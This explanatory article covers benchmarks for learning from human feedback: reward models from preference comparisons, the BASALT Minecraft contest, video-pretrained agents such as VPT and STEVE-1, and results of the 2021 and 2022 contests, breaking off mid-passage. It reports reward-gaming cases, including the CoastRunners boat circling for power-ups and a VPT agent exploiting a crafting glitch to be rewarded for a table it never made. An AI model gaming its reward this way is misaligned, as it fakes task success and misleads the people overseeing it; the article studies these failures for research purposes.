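# How foundation models change the value of benchmarks for learning from human feedback

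## What were benchmarks for learning from human feedback built to measure?

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result. Ordinarily, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to get a high total score. Learning from human feedback instead trains the agent from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or other human signals. A benchmark for this kind of learning withholds the reward function from the agent and measures how well the agent ends up doing what people want.

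Researchers wanted such benchmarks because hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways their designers don't foresee. In a well-known example from the boat racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to raise its score by circling forever to collect power-ups, and never finished the race. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, attributed the problem to treating the reward function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only one, possibly flawed, piece of evidence about what the designer wants. For many tasks, there isn't even a flawed reward function to start from. Whether a summary of an article is good, for example, depends on which details matter in that article, and nobody knows how to put that into code. Tasks that people can judge but for which nobody can easily write a reward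 function are called fuzzy tasks.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models

The most direct signal is a demonstration. A person does the task, and the computer records what was on the screen and which action the person took. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on these recordings to train a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on it. Both methods need someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that people struggle to demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. They can still tell good movement from bad when they see it.

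Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge which of two behaviours was better. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair isn't used. A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to score behaviour. The agent practises with these scores as its reward, while the system sends the person pairs of clips from that practice and the reward model trains on the growing set of answers. It matters that comparisons are collected throughout training. When the team collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same volley over and over.

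To get from choices to scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the reward model's total score over clip A, and R(B) for its total over clip B. Then:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, the chance would be 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice, so with a gap of 1 it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B.

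The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair that differs by 1, so comparisons alone can't determine the reward's zero point. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also treated the reward's scale as arbitrary, and re-normalised their reward model every 100,000 steps to keep training stable.

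The formula also allows for human error, which is one reason it became the prevalent approach, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But the predicted error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows, while people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

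### Atari and MuJoCo with the reward hidden

To test methods like this, researchers mostly borrowed tasks from reinforcement learning. Most were Atari console games or simple simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each task came with a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent while training it on human feedback, then used to measure the result. Christiano and colleagues did this on seven Atari games and eight robot tasks. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and between half an hour and five hours of clips to compare.

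The hidden reward also let experimenters replace the person with a program. When the agent asked for a comparison, the program chose whichever clip had earned more true reward. A simulated person costs nothing and answers at once, so a team can run dozens of variants of a method overnight. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still uses a synthetic labeller built on the true reward, with Bradley-Terry probabilities scaled to average 0.9.

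The set-up measures only how closely an agent can approach a known reward function from a limited number of answers. This is useful to know about an algorithm, but it is measured on tasks where nobody needed human feedback, because the reward function was already known. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the method would be of practical use where no reward function exists. They reported numbers for tasks with a known reward function, but for tasks without one they could offer only videos, such as one of Hopper, a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from under an hour of human feedback.

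### The case against the borrowed tasks

In 2021, a group led by Rohin Shah proposed replacing Atari and MuJoCo with BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks), a Minecraft contest held at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Their main complaint about the older benchmarks was that the environment reveals the goal.

In Pong, as Shah put it in his *Alignment Newsletter*, you either hit the ball back or you die, so an agent that is supposed to infer the goal from people has hardly any other goals to rule out. Minecraft players build, farm, explore and fight, so an agent that knows only that the game is Minecraft can infer little about what a particular person wants now.

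*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies adversarial imitation, in which one network (the discriminator) learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. The paper includes a test on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. Under the usual formula, minus log(1 − 0.5), the agent then receives a reward of about 0.69 at every step, whatever it does. Because the episode ends when the robot falls over, staying up longer earns more reward. The agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of expert level, and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. Shah describes this Hopper as having simply learned to stand still, but a reader who saw only the score in a results table would conclude that the agent had acquired a third of the expert's skill by imitation.

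The Atari evidence is weaker than the organisers made it sound. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no game reward, only a bonus for reaching situations the agents predicted badly. The better of their two main variants outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Shah and colleagues wrote in their proposal that such agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward", but an agent can beat random play without scoring high. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curiosity-driven agents could do worse than random play. Still, some scores came close to those of agents trained on the real reward, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to test whether an agent has learned the goal from people.

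A game's design can hint at the task in ways that small software edits, such as hiding the end of an episode from the agent, don't remove. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hid episode endings because they noticed that a robot's fall or a lost life encodes information about the task. They replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Burda and colleagues also hid the end-of-episode signal, but their agents still learned to stay alive. Dying sent the agents back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so curiosity alone was enough to make them avoid dying.

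Shah's other main objection is that researchers use the true reward to tune their methods. Every learning method has hyperparameters, settings such as the size of the network or the learning rate, and researchers choose them by trying several and keeping the best. With Atari or MuJoCo, "best" means the highest true reward. The hidden reward function therefore still influences the result, and the published count of human answers doesn't include that help. Someone with a truly fuzzy task has no true reward to tune against.

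### Four tasks and no reward function

The organisers picked tasks that a paragraph of English can describe but a program can't easily check, because anyone with an automatic test of success can turn it into a reward function. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) later published the instructions and time limits given to human demonstrators in the second year of the contest, along with how long the demonstrators took.

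| Task | What the player must do | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from open plains and stop inside a natural cave, without digging down to one | 3 min | 60 s |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 min | 84 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence a pen beside a village house and get two animals of one kind into it | 5 min | 119 s |
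| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the village's own style | 12 min | 391 s |

The tasks are fuzzy mostly in their details. Minecraft has no camera, so in the 2021 version the agent threw a snowball to mark the moment of the photograph, and judges considered both whether there was a waterfall and whether the picture was pretty. The two village tasks forbid harming the village, which for the human players meant not attacking villagers, damaging houses or farms, or taking animals from existing pens. The instructions for the house asked for slight deviations from the neighbouring buildings within the same style, which is hard to program even though a person can follow it easily.

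Entrants received recordings of people doing each task and could use them, ignore them, or gather another kind of feedback. They could even write a reward function, though the organisers expected the tasks to be too fuzzy for that to be worthwhile. The main restriction was that entrants could not extract hidden information from the Minecraft simulator, because people deploying a robot can't directly read the state of the physical world. The behavioural cloning program that the organisers supplied as a starting point showed that plain imitation wasn't enough. On the waterfall task, it learned to walk towards waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring the water is a tiny fraction of what a demonstrator does.

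The competition proposal listed two aims, solving the tasks and using human feedback sparingly, but the second appeared only in the rules. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang et al., 2022) reports that the organisers retrained the leading entries with at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, to check that the results held up. The leaderboard measured only how good the behaviour looked, so within those limits an agent that used one hour of feedback had no scoring advantage over one that used ten.

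### Scoring by human judges

The organisers recorded every agent in the same set of fresh Minecraft worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents in the same world, and decided which had done the task better. Milani and colleagues explain in *BEDD* that comparison suits these tasks because it is hard to decide what mark out of ten an agent deserves for building half an animal pen, and hard to keep marks for different agents on the same scale.

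The rating system TrueSkill then turned the verdicts into scores. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, who describe it in *TrueSkill*, built it at Microsoft to match players on Xbox Live. It represents each competitor's skill as a bell curve, with the mean as the best estimate and the width as the uncertainty. It models performance in a match as skill plus random noise. The higher performance wins, unless the two are within a set margin, which makes the match a draw. After a win, the winner's mean goes up and the loser's goes down. The changes are larger when the result is a surprise, and larger for a competitor whose skill is still uncertain. A newcomer on Xbox Live starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3 (about 8.3). In the 2021 contest, it took thousands of comparisons to get a stable ranking, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 for each entry.

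TrueSkill generalises Elo, the chess rating system, and the common logistic form of Elo is the Bradley-Terry model. The same statistical approach turns a person's choices into a reward for training and judges' choices into a ranking. In both cases, the choices determine only the differences between scores.

The contest needed one overall winner from four tasks, so the organisers put the tasks on a common scale before averaging. Their first plan was to subtract the mean of all the entrants' scores on a task and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. This misfires when everybody does about equally well, or equally badly. Take three agents with scores of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 on the house task. Their standard deviation is 0.08, so the leader gets +1.22. Now take three agents with 21, 25 and 29 on the cave task: the standard deviation is 3.27 and the leader again gets +1.22. A lead of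 a tenth of a point, far below the uncertainty in the ratings, would count for as much as a lead of four points. The organisers therefore never let the divisor fall below 1:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

The mean and standard deviation here are those of the entrants' scores on that task, and are unrelated to the uncertainty that TrueSkill assigns to each competitor. With the floor, the leader on the house task gets +0.1.

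A score of zero means average for that year's field. If the same agent entered a year later against better rivals, its score would drop. The winners' overall scores, 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022, therefore don't show whether agents improved. Shah and colleagues warned in the retrospective against comparing scores between years for this reason. Measuring improvement requires putting old and new agents into the same matches, or at least having judges compare both with the same fixed opponents. *BEDD* makes the second option possible by providing recordings and verdicts for 17 agents and players from the 2022 contest.

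Human judging also has drawbacks. It cost about $100 per entry by the organisers' estimate, a second panel would give different scores, and a low score doesn't show why an entry did badly. The organisers accepted these drawbacks because any cheaper measure would have needed a formal specification of the tasks, and they had deliberately chosen tasks without one.

### When the agent already knows how people play

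Most entrants in 2021 would train agents from scratch, but the designers had also considered pretraining. One of Shah's reasons for choosing Minecraft was that YouTube had enough Minecraft video for someone to try building a "GPT-3 for Minecraft". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text and could then attempt many tasks from a written prompt alone.

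The organisers sketched a possible Minecraft version. Researchers would first collect YouTube videos with their automatic captions and train a model to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the caption. They would then train an agent to choose actions that produce the predicted frames, so that it imitates what a person would do in a video with that caption. Finally, they would write a caption for each BASALT task that gets the agent to carry it out. That caption would be the only human feedback on the task. *Learning to Play Minecraft with Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a similar system that OpenAI built within a year by a different method, training on unlabelled video and a small amount of labelled play.

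GPT-3 and VPT are both foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, which means that the model learns to predict hidden parts of the data, such as a word or a video frame. When the data record human behaviour, the model acquires a behavioural prior, a set of tendencies to act in certain ways before it has received any feedback on the task. The 2022 contest kept the same four tasks but was built around such a prior, which changed how entrants were meant to solve them. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues write in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) that entrants started from an agent that could already move around and explore the Minecraft world.

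These benchmarks were meant to improve feedback efficiency, which is how much human feedback on the task a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A behavioural prior makes feedback efficiency harder to interpret. The gameplay videos that thousands of people uploaded to YouTube count as zero feedback, because those people weren't giving feedback on the task, such as building a waterfall. An agent that needs ten comparisons where another needed a thousand may have a better way of learning from comparisons, but it may also have already seen many waterfalls in the videos.

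On one reading, pretraining makes the older benchmarks obsolete. BASALT's designers left Atari because an agent could score well there without learning anything from people about the goal, and a strong enough prior brings that problem back, since the agent can now get hints about what to do from the model instead of the game. An agent that wanders into caves because players generally do would pass FindCave without knowing that the task was to find one. On the other reading, pretraining makes the benchmarks more informative. Agents that start from nothing can fail because they can't cross a river or place a block, and then the judges are mostly comparing basic skills. In 2021, every entry got roughly the same score on the house task. If all the entrants have the same basic skills, the remaining differences have more to do with how well each method conveyed what people wanted. Researchers can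 test the two readings by holding the pretrained model fixed and changing only the feedback. The judges will hardly notice the change if the first reading is right, but the ranking should change if the second is.

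## What does a video-pretrained game agent know before anyone gives it feedback?

To judge a feedback method that starts from a pretrained model, researchers first need to know what the model does without feedback. In the 2022 BASALT contest, that model was VPT. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the model before and after further training, which help distinguish what it can do from what it tends to do.

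### Working out the key presses

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, but VPT's training videos came from the web and showed only the screen. So the team hired contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, a network that infers the player's action at each frame from a stretch of video.

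Inferring a player's action from video is much easier than choosing what to do next, because the network gets the frames after the action as well as the frames before it. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player pressed E. A policy (the network that plays the game) has to predict that key press before the inventory opens, based on what the player seems to intend. Given the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth of the data that behavioural cloning did. The best version trained on 1,962 hours of play and got 90.6% of key presses right on held-out recordings. About 100 hours would have done nearly as well, and Baker and colleagues estimate that the contractor data they needed would have cost about $2,000.

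They then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter removed segments with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with its best guess at the action. Finally, behavioural cloning trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict those guesses. At each moment t, training makes this penalty as small as possible:

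−log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here o_1 to o_t are the frames so far, a_t is the action the inverse dynamics model inferred, and π is the probability the policy gives to that action. Training took nine days on 720 GPUs.

Nobody told the model which videos showed good play or what any player was trying to achieve. The designers did influence which habits it learned, though. People do nothing on 35% of frames, because they are waiting for something or have stepped away. Early versions of the policy often did nothing on more than 95% of frames, so the team removed idle frames from the data.

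### Left alone in a new world

Baker and colleagues put the pretrained model into new worlds for an hour at a time. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks, swam, hunted animals, ate berries and took items from village chests. It could also climb by repeatedly jumping and quickly placing a block under itself.

These skills are hard to learn by trial and error. The model plays with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, and getting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row while facing a tree. An agent that flipped a coin at each step to decide whether to attack would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. An agent that the team trained from scratch by reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably.

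But the pretrained model made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. A crafting table is the workbench a player needs to make most tools. The low count could mean that the model can't make one, or that it usually does something else.

The team fine-tuned the model on videos of people starting a new world, which they picked by keywords such as "let's play episode 1". The model then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behaviour. Since these videos were already part of the 70,000 hours used in pretraining, most of the gain probably came from a change in what the model tended to do rather than in what it knew.

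Training on recordings of contractors building a basic house in ten minutes had a far larger effect. The model then made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks as the original model, and it began to make wooden and stone tools. Part of this gain may have come from better data. The recordings included the actual key presses, which had to be guessed for the web videos, and they came from the same game software as the tests, whereas web videos can look slightly different.

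If the 213 is relative to the 0.19, the fine-tuned model was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times as many as the contractors. A player rarely needs more than a few, so the 213 does not measure skill. The model had learned to make crafting tables, as people do when they start building a house, and it apparently kept making them.

The untuned model's behaviour is also a poor guide to how well it will respond to further training. Its results stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, but the results after fine-tuning on house-building kept improving until the end. Of the three model sizes compared, the largest did best after fine-tuning even though the smallest had done best before it, so choosing a model by benchmarking only the untuned versions would have meant fine-tuning the wrong one.

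### Diamonds, and a penalty for drifting

The team also fine-tuned VPT by reinforcement learning to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Their hand-written reward function gave points for each item along the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to 8 points for the pickaxe. The experiment shows how much a behavioural prior helps when every agent has the same reward function, though it doesn't involve learning from human feedback.

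Reinforcement learning can destroy skills before they earn any reward. To smelt iron, for example, an agent needs wood, stone, a furnace and ore, so it gets no reward for smelting until it has learned all the earlier steps. The pretrained model was trained on videos of players smelting iron, but while it practises chopping trees, each update to the network can weaken whatever it learned about furnaces, and the reward does not prevent this. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

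Baker and colleagues countered it with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Write p(a) for the probability that the pretrained policy gives to action a, and q(a) for the probability that the policy in training gives to it. The penalty is:

ρ × Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all actions, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained policy would use a furnace 10% of the time in some situation. If training cuts that to 5%, the sum is only 0.02. If training cuts it to 0.1%, the sum is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can therefore use the furnace less often with little penalty, as long as it doesn't stop using it altogether.

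The penalty also helps with exploration. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for acting at random, but random actions will almost never produce a log when getting one takes 60 correct actions. With the KL penalty, an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another acts as a human player might. The team lowered ρ slightly after every round of training, from 0.2 to about 0.03 by the end, so that the agent could eventually depart from human habits when doing so earned more reward.

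Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already make before reinforcement learning began. With the penalty, and after the extra training on videos of new worlds, it matched or beat people with the same goal on everything except the pickaxe itself:

| Item | Share of episodes, agent | Share of episodes, people |
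|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

This agent became a specialist. According to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), it starts every episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. *GROOT* (2023), which compares several Minecraft agents, reports that it looks for trees wherever the experimenters put it and has lost most abilities that don't lead to diamonds. It explores worse than the version that only imitated people. The KL penalty preserved smelting long enough for the reward to reinforce it, but most skills never earned any reward. If given the BASALT waterfall task, the agent would presumably look for a tree instead.

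### Crafting that produced nothing

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, retells another failure from the early reinforcement learning runs. Jeff Clune, one of its authors, also worked on VPT. If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients have moved into place, the item can appear in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use it, and the game's statistics don't record any crafting. The reward function checked only for the item, so it rewarded the agent anyway. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without having a table, and then had nothing on which to make a pickaxe.

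The version with extra training on new worlds didn't do this. The researchers guess that it was more inclined to craft properly because it had spent more time on videos of players doing so. An agent that often makes a real table goes on to make tools and mine ore, which earn much more. If it later comes across the trick, the quick reward is worth less than the rewards it would lose by not having a working table.

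The two accounts of this episode don't quite match. Dharna and colleagues report that false crafting was probably the main reason reinforcement learning directly from the original VPT model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this agent got as far as iron ore and furnaces, and that it went no further because the original model rarely smelted iron. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better, so the agent in the 2022 results must have made real tools. Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier run.

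A model trained on 70,000 hours of people playing Minecraft still learned to fake a table when the reward allowed it. People in those videos make tables to use them. Predicting their key presses gave the model the movements and a tendency to perform them in the usual order, but no reason to prefer a working table to a picture of one.

### From feedback to prompts

VPT takes no instructions, so Baker and colleagues trained it further on 17,000 hours of captioned video, hoping it would connect what players said they would do with what they did next. When they gave it the sentence "I'm going to explore", it travelled farther than usual, and they described the result as weakly steerable.

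In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) got much better control for about $60 of computing. They combined VPT with MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns text or a short clip into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to text and clips that go together.

The first step was to teach VPT to pursue a goal, using about a month of recorded play. A program picked a random later moment in each recording, took the 16 frames leading up to it, and gave VPT MineCLIP's embedding of those frames as the goal. VPT then learned to predict the actions that had led there. If a player ended up digging a hole, the recording became an example of how to dig one. Nobody had to write labels, because the program took each goal from the recording itself.

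Lifshitz and colleagues trained a second, small network to turn MineCLIP's embedding of an instruction into its embedding of a matching clip. The training data were about 2,000 clips that they labelled by hand in a few hours, plus 8,000 instructions written by a language model. When a user writes an instruction, the network predicts the embedding of a clip that would match it, and the policy uses that embedding as its goal.

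Even so, the policy often ignored the goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. The remedy came from image generators. At each step, the system computes a score for every action twice, with the goal and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

final score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

Suppose the user wants the agent to dig. Without the goal, digging scores 0 and walking scores 3. With the goal, digging scores 1 and walking scores 2, so walking still wins. With λ = 1, digging gets 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 and walking gets 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. If these were the only two actions, the chance of digging would rise from 27% to 73%. The formula reduces the influence of the agent's habits on which skill it uses, without changing the skills themselves.

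STEVE-1 robustly completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. The $60 training cost excludes the nine days of pretraining on 720 processors and the contractors' recordings that it reused, but a user who starts from the published models doesn't pay for those. To get plain VPT to dig, someone would have to collect recordings of digging or write a reward for it. With STEVE-1, they can type a sentence and try another if the agent does the wrong thing. The 2,000 labels are also a kind of human feedback, but people provided them only once, and they serve for every later instruction.

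Prompting replaces feedback only where the prompt can express what the person wants. In STEVE-1, a goal is 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, of video. A clip that short can show a waterfall, but it can't express "don't harm the villagers", which is a condition on everything the agent does. Lifshitz and colleagues measured mostly simple outcomes, such as distance travelled and the number of logs, seeds or dirt blocks collected. For longer tasks like building, they got much better results by giving the agent a sequence of short instructions, so a person had to supply the plan.

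### Agents that play many games

VPT and STEVE-1 work only in Minecraft. The game agents of 2025 and 2026 learn from many games, and some start from a model that was also trained on a large part of the web's text.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) recovers the missing key presses in a different way. Some players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. A network detects the pressed buttons, and the team masks the picture so that the agent can't copy it. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. Without tuning for particular games, the agent had some success on tasks in a test set of ten commercial games, as judged by people.

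To test what carries over to a new game, the researchers left a game out of pretraining, then trained the agent on 30 hours of play from it and compared it with an identical network without pretraining. In a 3D action game, pretraining raised the success rate by 52% on combat and 25% on navigation, but by only 5% on tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. The agent seems to carry over general skills in movement and fighting, but still has to learn the rules of a particular game.

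NitroGen can't follow instructions, so its designers chose test tasks where the opening frame makes it clear what to do. That's reasonable for measuring skill, but Shah's group rejected Atari because its games have this same property.

*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) started with a model that handles both images and text, and trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play along with other material. This agent does take instructions, but the team had to work to make it obey them. If the instructions made the up arrow the jump key, it might still press the space bar, because that was the jump key in most of its training games. It also tended to press W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever was on the screen. To fix this, the team swapped keys at random in the training data and described the new layout in the instructions, so the agent could no longer choose the right key by habit alone.

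*Game-TARS* also shows that scoring an agent on how well it predicts human actions can be misleading. More than 90% of the actions in the recordings repeat the previous action, so a model can score well by repeating the last action. With ordinary training, the agent predicted 59% of actions correctly, but only 12% of those where the player switched actions. The team then halved the weight of each further repeat in training. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on switches rose to 39%, and the agent succeeded more often when it played.

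The team tested the agent on four browser games it had not seen and gave it the basic rules in writing. In two of them, it beat people who were also new to the games. The conditions were generous, because the games paused while the agent computed and the team reported the agent's best result from five or more runs. For the people, the team reported the best score among at least four players.

SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, built on its Gemini model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments. It follows spoken-style requests, sketches and multi-step instructions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA, and 71% for people. The comparison with people covers only games in SIMA 2's training set (Google DeepMind, 2025). For other games, the published comparison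 is only with SIMA.

The two games in that comparison test different kinds of prior knowledge. SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft play, but Gemini had learned a lot about Minecraft from the web, and the team wanted to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. Gemini had much less to draw on for ASKA, a Viking survival game that had been available only since June 2024. An agent may therefore have learned a great deal about an "unseen" game without ever having played it.

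By October 2026, general models could finish Minecraft. Four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times on the Easy setting, and used about $520 worth of tokens. Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test*, describes how Google DeepMind is also using EVE Online, a space game, to study memory and planning over long periods. The Minecraft run took great skill, but the agents needed very little information about what people wanted, because the goal was to kill the dragon and a program can check whether it is dead. In BASALT's house task, by contrast, the agent has to decide for itself when a house fits in with its neighbours.

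## What changed when the same Minecraft contest was rerun with a pretrained agent?

In 2022, the organisers of BASALT repeated the contest with the same four tasks, but gave every team VPT, an agent that could already play Minecraft. They wrote in their NeurIPS announcement, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, that they expected teams to fine-tune it. Comparing the two years is close to a natural experiment, though not a clean one, because the organisers also changed the demonstrations, the game software and the judges.

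### The rules in both years

Each team submitted four trained agents and the code that trained them. The organisers reran the leading teams' code on a machine with one graphics processor, allowing four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks combined. Contractors would provide any feedback a program needed during training, after reading instructions of up to ten pages. VPT's pretraining had used about 1,600 times as many processor-days as the rules allowed, so no team could have built a similar model within the limits.

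Teams couldn't upload a large finished model either. In 2021, the organisers removed every file over 30 MB before retraining, to keep out pretrained models and large datasets, according to *Problem Statements* on AIcrowd, the website that hosted the contest. VPT's parameters take up about 2 GB at four bytes each. The 2022 rules, in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, kept the 30 MB limit but exempted VPT, which the organisers installed on the retraining machine in advance. Teams could also use other public models that had not been trained on Minecraft data.

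In 2021, the organisers hoped that averaging scores over four tasks would encourage teams to use general methods instead of programming each task by hand. The 2022 rules explicitly permitted hard-coded instructions for moving the player. The winners in both years programmed a good deal by hand.

These were the main differences between the contests:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft model supplied | None | VPT |
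| Demonstrations per task | 40 to 80 | 778 to 5,466 |
| Crafting | No inventory screen needed | Open the inventory and use the mouse |
| Judges | Small pool of hired contractors | 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Human players in the ranking | None | Two experts |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |

The extra demonstrations make it especially hard to isolate the effect of VPT. An agent that learns by imitation should do better with thousands of cave searches to copy than with 80, even without pretraining. The new controls, by contrast, made crafting harder, but they also matched the mouse and keyboard controls that VPT had learned to use.

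The organisers also changed the baseline, the program they supplied as a starting point. It used behavioural cloning in both years, but the 2021 version trained a network from scratch and the 2022 version fine-tuned VPT. A 2022 team that only matched the baseline therefore already had a pretrained agent.

The number of submissions nearly doubled, partly because of a new introductory track in which a program scored agents on making a diamond shovel. But the published leaderboard grew only from 10 teams to 11. In their report on the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues concluded that most of the newcomers were less experienced.

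### 2021: three methods with similar scores

| Entry | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 2.81 | −0.23 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.26 |

KAIROS, a team of four that included two researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, won the $5,000 first prize by combining learning with hand-written code. The agent was controlled by a state machine, a program that switches between set stages such as searching and building. To decide when to switch, it used a network that sorted what the agent saw into twelve types, such as caves, mountains and animals. The system also estimated the agent's position from its past actions and the game's walking speed of 4.317 metres a second.

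A second network learned to navigate from the demonstrations after the team removed every action except movement. KAIROS scripted most of what the agent couldn't learn from the data. In the cave task, for example, when the first network assigned a high probability to the agent being in a cave, a script threw the snowball that ended the attempt.

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average score on the other three tasks was −0.05, roughly the middle of the field. It also won a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour, although scripts produced much of that behaviour.

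The network that recognised scenes learned from about 82,000 human-labelled images. At one second per image, labelling them would have taken almost 23 hours. The labelling didn't break the ten-hour limit, which covered only feedback given while the training code was running.

The runner-up, obsidian, used no extra labels and much less knowledge of the game. Its method, inverse Q-learning (IQ-Learn), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A Q-function estimates how much total reward will follow each possible action. Normally an agent learns it from a known reward function, but IQ-Learn infers it from the demonstrations. The learned Q-function implicitly contains both a reward function and a policy, so the agent doesn't have to alternate between learning one and learning the other. The team used the same algorithm for all four tasks and changed only a few settings, such as network size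 and training length.

The agent's memory was important. AIcrowd pointed out to entrants that the baseline had none, so it could not distinguish a waterfall it had made from one it had found. With a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, obsidian's agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues report that this often decided whether an attempt succeeded.

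NotYourRL came third, and its experience shows how a reward model can pass its own test without helping the agent. The team planned to combine demonstrations with preference comparisons, but ran out of time to collect human judgements. They had a program label pairs of clips by three rules:

- A clip of a human player beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A later clip beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end of an attempt.

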